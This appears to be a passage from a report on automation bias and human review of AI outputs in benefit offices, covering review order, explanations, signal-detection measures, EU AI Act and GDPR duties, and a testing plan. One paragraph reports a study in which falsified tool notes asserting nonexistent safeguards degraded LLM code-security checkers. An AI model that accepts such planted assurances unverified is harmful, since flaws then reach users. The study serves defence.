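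When the AI is good, judging a case before seeing its opinion may even make decisions worse. *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of the trial by Everett and colleagues mentioned earlier, gives average scores of 85% for clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first, 82% for those who saw it second and 75% for those without it. The three-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored 87%, so the advice they saw first was usually good.

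The best order therefore depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose judging first produces 15 more correct decisions in every 100 cases where the system is wrong, and three fewer in every 100 where it is right. Judging first then helps overall only if the system is wrong in more than one case in six. An office could require officers to judge first only on the kinds of file where tests have found the system weak, and on a random sample of the others to measure how often officers change their minds.

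Committing to an answer can also make people harder to correct. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which 27 participants' first answers to reasoning puzzles differed from an AI system's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer, after adjustment for who was right. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted AI recommendations more when these matched their own judgment. These responses are not necessarily mistakes, since agreement between independent judgments is a good reason for confidence. But an officer who is confident in a wrong initial answer may benefit little from a second opinion.

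### When explanations help

Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an output easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations helped only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A fraud alert might list "irregular income" and "recent change of address" as risk factors. Both could be true of an honest claimant, so confirming them barely helps the officer judge the claim. If the alert instead gives the date of a wage payment the claimant didn't report, the officer can look for it in his bank statement in a few seconds.

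In other studies, explanations made people rely on AI more. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research by Vered and colleagues in which some explanations increased automation bias. *Who Does What?* describes a study by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers. Readers can mistake fluent writing for evidence of care even when it contains nothing they can check.

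Asking people to work with the explanation may be better than just displaying it. *First Impressions* (2026) mentions a study by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved predictions of diabetes. In a study that *AI Watchdog* cites, showing only part of an AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more.

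### Prompts that raise contrary evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools that make it harder to accept an output without thinking. A reflection machine shows the reviewer questions, such as whether another interpretation is possible or what the system might have missed. A defeater presents a specific problem with the output. For an officer reviewing a fraud alert, an undercutting defeater might be a warning that the earnings data are three months old, while a rebutting defeater might be a payslip that contradicts the alert. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters as a remedy for automation bias because these show the reviewer the contrary evidence.

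They haven't tested either tool, and they acknowledge that each could fail in several ways. Reviewers with only seconds to decide can't use a reflection machine. Those who see the same questions every day may type anything to dismiss them, and too many defeaters could overload people or teach them to ignore warnings. A prompt that takes 30 seconds would add three hours and 20 minutes to a day of 400 files, but about 18 minutes to a day of 35.

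Jovchevski and colleagues think people are less likely to defer to a reflection machine because it asks questions instead of giving answers. That seems right for a question such as "What else could explain this?" But if the machine always asks about identity and never about irregular wages, it still directs the officer's attention.

A second AI system that an office uses to look for contrary evidence can also trust the first too much. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with language models that checked computer code for security flaws. The models received notes from an analysis tool, and the researchers had falsified some of the notes. In 16,572 checks, false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models often looked at the code and rejected them. False assurances that a safeguard existed reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points.

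Telling the models to treat the assurances as claims to verify worked in the first set of tests but not in a later one. Having a model verify each note separately before it judged the code worked better. When the notes contained false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. Another model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. If benefit systems behave the same way, a note that reads "identity confirmed" needs checking at least as much as a fraud alert does. The separate checks need extra computing time, and the model doing them needs access to the original documents.

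Prompts can make reviewers more suspicious without making them any better at recognising errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes a trial of five designs with 290 participants that separated these effects with two standard measures. Applied to reviewers who look for wrong outputs, they are:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, F is the share of correct outputs they mistakenly reject, and Z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher d′ means that reviewers are better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. A lower c means that they are readier to reject anything. Suppose an office introduces prompts and gets these results:

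| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught (H) | 75% | 88% |
| Correct outputs rejected (F) | 5% | 12.5% |
| Ability to tell them apart (d′) | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Reluctance to reject (c) | 0.49 | −0.01 |

The prompts catch more errors, but only because officers reject more of everything. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, the office catches 13 more errors and rejects about 740 more correct outputs. That might still be worthwhile if a missed error makes someone lose their home and a mistaken rejection only delays a file by a day.

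### Reasons, training and feedback

If reviewers had to give reasons for every decision, disagreeing would take no longer than agreeing. The officer with 70 files a day spent five minutes accepting an output and 25 rejecting one. If she spent one minute writing reasons for either decision, every file would take six minutes. She could then reject all seven wrong outputs and still finish her 70 files in seven hours. The reasons should name a fact from the file, since she could write "I agree with the score" without checking anything.

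An equal duty to give reasons for both decisions needs testing, because people can learn to write empty ones. Jovchevski and colleagues describe the nearest evidence, an experiment by Skitka and her colleagues. Participants made fewer errors of both commission and omission when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Being accountable for following a moving target, a different part of the task, didn't help. This suggests judging officers on whether their decisions were right, which takes more work than counting files because somebody has to investigate the decisions again.

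Training has had mixed results, even for errors that don't involve AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who learned about common reasoning errors made fewer mistakes in written cases that tested for them. But Sherbino found that training in cognitive forcing didn't reduce medical students' errors in computer-based cases. Wrong recommendations still influenced the Pakistani doctors after their course in evaluating AI output. An office should therefore test any course, preferably by training half its officers first and comparing how many seeded errors each half catches.

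A test straight after the course may miss what happens once people get used to a system. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that his own research linked direct answers, rather than help with deliberation, to greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made people worse at noticing even obvious errors. He recommends testing officials after repeated exposure to a system and continuing to monitor them.

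Feedback on outcomes might also keep officers alert. It should include a random sample of reinvestigated decisions, because many wrongly refused claimants never appeal. But immediate feedback and pay for correct answers didn't remove over-reliance in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Most offices can't give feedback nearly that fast, because it may take months to establish whether a claim was honest.

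### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them properly. Under Article 14(4)(b), the people responsible for oversight must be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, a tendency the Act calls "automation bias". They must also be able to understand the system's limits and to disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

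These duties cover many systems used in policing, courts and decisions about public benefits, but they don't apply yet. They were due to start for these uses in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, which entered into force on 27 July, moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

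Article 14(4)(b) is weaker than it may sound, because reviewers who are aware of automation bias may still be unable to resist it. An office could put a warning on every screen and still miss most wrong outputs. The article doesn't set a minimum detection rate or a schedule for testing reviewers. Article 26's requirement of support and authority may be more useful to an officer with 63 seconds per file, since it gives her grounds to argue that she can't do the job in that time.

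Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to, but each requires safeguards. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a token human reviewer doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider the relevant data.

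In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 to a company that only supplied a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, whom the bank then refused. SCHUFA gave the applicant only general information about its method and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get the score explained, because the bank couldn't explain it and SCHUFA wouldn't have been required to do so.

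The ruling lets people challenge a shared score at its source instead of fighting every institution that uses it. But the case was about contracts, so the court didn't decide whether the same rule covers a fraud score that a vendor sends to a benefit office, and it didn't say how strong the score's influence has to be. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. But a high agreement rate can also occur when a lender reaches the same decisions independently, as the university admissions experiment showed. Randomly varying when reviewers see a score would better test its influence.

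### Telling a review from a signature

A regulator who wants to know whether anyone reviewed a file needs more than the name at the bottom. Several records can help, though each can mislead:

| What to inspect | What suggests a mere signature | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Approvals within a few seconds | The officer read the file earlier |
| Documents opened | Nobody opened the payslip that clears the claimant | Another screen already showed its contents |
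| Written reasons | The same sentence in hundreds of files | The office supplies wording for simple cases |
| First judgments | Officers record them after seeing the score | The office never asked for independent ones |
| Seeded errors | Most get through | The test used unusually hard errors |
| Staff records | Managers criticise people who override | Those overrides were mistakes |

The regulator should choose the files and plant some errors without telling the office which week to expect them. Otherwise staff may review carefully for that week and then go back to signing without checking. The regulator should also ask an officer to reject an output while an inspector watches. If she needs three passwords and a manager's approval, she has little practical power to override the system.

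### Why a second vendor may not be enough

Systems from different companies often share errors, as Kim, Garg and colleagues found with language models. An office that buys a second system to catch the first one's mistakes gains little if both have the same weaknesses.

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish two reasons why models built from the same data fail on the same person. Suppose a training method gets a certain claimant wrong 30% of the time. If the cause is random choices during training, each new run on the same data has an independent 30% chance of failing, so three runs will all fail 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If the cause is that 30% of possible datasets contain too little information about people like him, every model trained on one of those datasets will fail. Rerunning the training doesn't help, so all three models fail 30% of the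 time.

More independent data can solve the second problem. If one claimant in 1,000 has a rare pattern of work, a random set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing nobody with that pattern (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Getting that chance below 1% takes about 4,600 records, and each further tenfold reduction takes roughly another 2,300. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid this kind of increase in data.

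Dividing the same data among several vendors doesn't remove the limit. If three vendors split 3,000 records equally, the chance that all of them lack the rare pattern is 5%, the same as for one vendor with all 3,000. But each vendor now has a 37% chance of lacking it, so the claimant has more systems to try but each is less reliable. Before buying a second system, an office should therefore ask where its training data came from and test both systems on the same files.

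### Ensembles and randomised decisions

Hedden and Raghavan suggest a combined system, called an ensemble, which might decide by majority vote. An ensemble can improve accuracy and still increase the number of people whom every institution rejects. Suppose three lenders use different scores, each lender wrongly refuses 20% of reliable borrowers, and the errors are independent. If all three adopt the majority verdict, each wrongly refuses only 10.4%. But the share of reliable borrowers whom every lender refuses rises from 0.8% to 10.4%, because all three now give the same answer. A benefit office that makes the only decision on a claim gets the greater accuracy without this disadvantage. If the scores share most of their errors, the vote improves accuracy little in either case.

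Kathleen Creel, whose views Hedden and Raghavan discuss, prefers to have each firm randomise some of its decisions. If three lenders each independently approve a borderline applicant with a probability of 50%, all three will refuse him 12.5% of the time. If they shared a fixed cut-off just above his score, all three would always refuse him. Randomising makes each lender less consistent, because two people with identical applications can get different answers. Lenders will also approve some people who can't repay and refuse others who could.

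A benefit office can randomise which files get a second full review and which system's score an officer sees. This produces useful evidence without deciding entitlement by lottery, which an office shouldn't do because a claimant who meets the conditions has a right to the money. Claimants chosen for extra review may wait longer.

### Keeping texts from becoming alike

Prompting a model for variety is easy, but varied wording may not contain more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts for metaphors, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. Among the replies they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest prompts. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the share of unclassifiable replies roughly doubled. The researchers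 didn't check whether the metaphors were any good. Asking the model which facts from the interview the summary left out would be more useful to a caseworker than asking for an unusual summary.

Personalised models might preserve differences in style. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, studied this with mathematics and simulations. In their simplest mixed case, each writer settles at a weighted average of her own preferred style and that of a shared model:

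final style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style

Here λ is the pressure to conform to the model's wording, from 0 to 1. Suppose one caseworker prefers formal wording 20% of the time and another 80%, while the model uses it 60% of the time. If λ is 0.5, they end up at 40% and 70%, so the gap between them halves. If λ is 0.9, they end up at 56% and 62%. A model that adapts to each writer can leave them further apart.

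The analysis is about style and contains no data on real writers. Even if personalisation works as predicted, it may bring back inconsistent letters that claimants find hard to follow. A model trained on one caseworker's old files may also learn to omit whatever she usually omits. Different phrasing would then hide that her notes and the model's summary came from the same narrow view.

If the caseworker writes the first draft, it should keep more of what they noticed, but only if the model doesn't rewrite it. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, even a light edit could reverse an argument. An office could have the caseworker write brief notes, keep them unchanged, and use the model only to list possible omissions. If notes take five minutes per interview, 20 interviews a day would take 100 minutes. The office can test whether that time is worthwhile by randomly assigning interviews to each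 method and checking the results against recordings.

### A review plan for a benefits office

Suppose an office has four officers and a fraud system that raises 400 alerts a day. At 12 minutes per check, including written reasons, the officers can review 140 files a day. The office raises the alert threshold until about 118 files a day are flagged, and an alert can stop a payment only if an officer confirms it. The office fills the rest of the 140 places with about 20 unflagged claims and two planted false alerts. The system hides the flag until the officer has recorded her first judgment. She can still guess that most of her files are flagged, but she can't be sure about any one of them.

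For each file, the office logs:

- the officer's first judgment and how confident she was
- the output exactly as it appeared, with the software version
- the documents she opened and the time she spent
- her final decision and the fact that supports it
- where each piece of evidence came from, so that a bank's refusal that relied on the same score doesn't count as a second source
- any appeal, reinvestigation or correction

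The planted files concern invented claimants, and a supervisor removes them before they affect any records. Other staff reinvestigate a random sample of real decisions without seeing the output or what the officer decided. In a quarter with 60 working days, the tests are:

| Test | Files | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Planted false alerts | 120 | How many wrong alerts officers catch |
| Unflagged claims in the queue | 1,200 | How much fraud the system misses |
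| Rejected alerts, reinvestigated | 100 | How often officers reject a correct alert |
| Confirmed alerts, reinvestigated | 200 | How often officers refuse an honest claimant |

If officers catch 96 of the 120 planted alerts, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 72% to 86%. The office looks at which kinds of error the officers missed and changes the screen or the training to address them. If each reinvestigation takes an hour, 300 of them take about 43 working days a quarter, compared with the 240 that the four officers work. That is a lot of time, and an office that can't spare it should use the system for fewer decisions.

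The reinvestigated refusals decide whether the system stays in use. Suppose a large check before launch found that 5% of refusals were wrong when officers worked without the system. The office can then fix these rules in advance:

- **Three or fewer wrong refusals in 200:** the 95% interval lies entirely below 5%, so the office carries on.
- **Four to 16:** the result is unclear. The office reinvestigates another 200 refusals, and meanwhile no payment stops unless a second officer, who hasn't seen the score or the first decision, agrees.
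- **Seventeen or more:** the interval lies entirely above 5%, so the office suspends the system and reopens every refusal it contributed to that quarter.

A system that leaves the error rate at exactly 5% will usually fall in the middle group, and will trigger a suspension by chance in about one quarter in 40. The office should also count wrong refusals separately for groups such as people with irregular wages. The system is suspended immediately if a log entry shows that an alert stopped a payment before anyone opened the file, or if the software is updated. After an update, the system runs silently until it has passed the same accuracy tests again.
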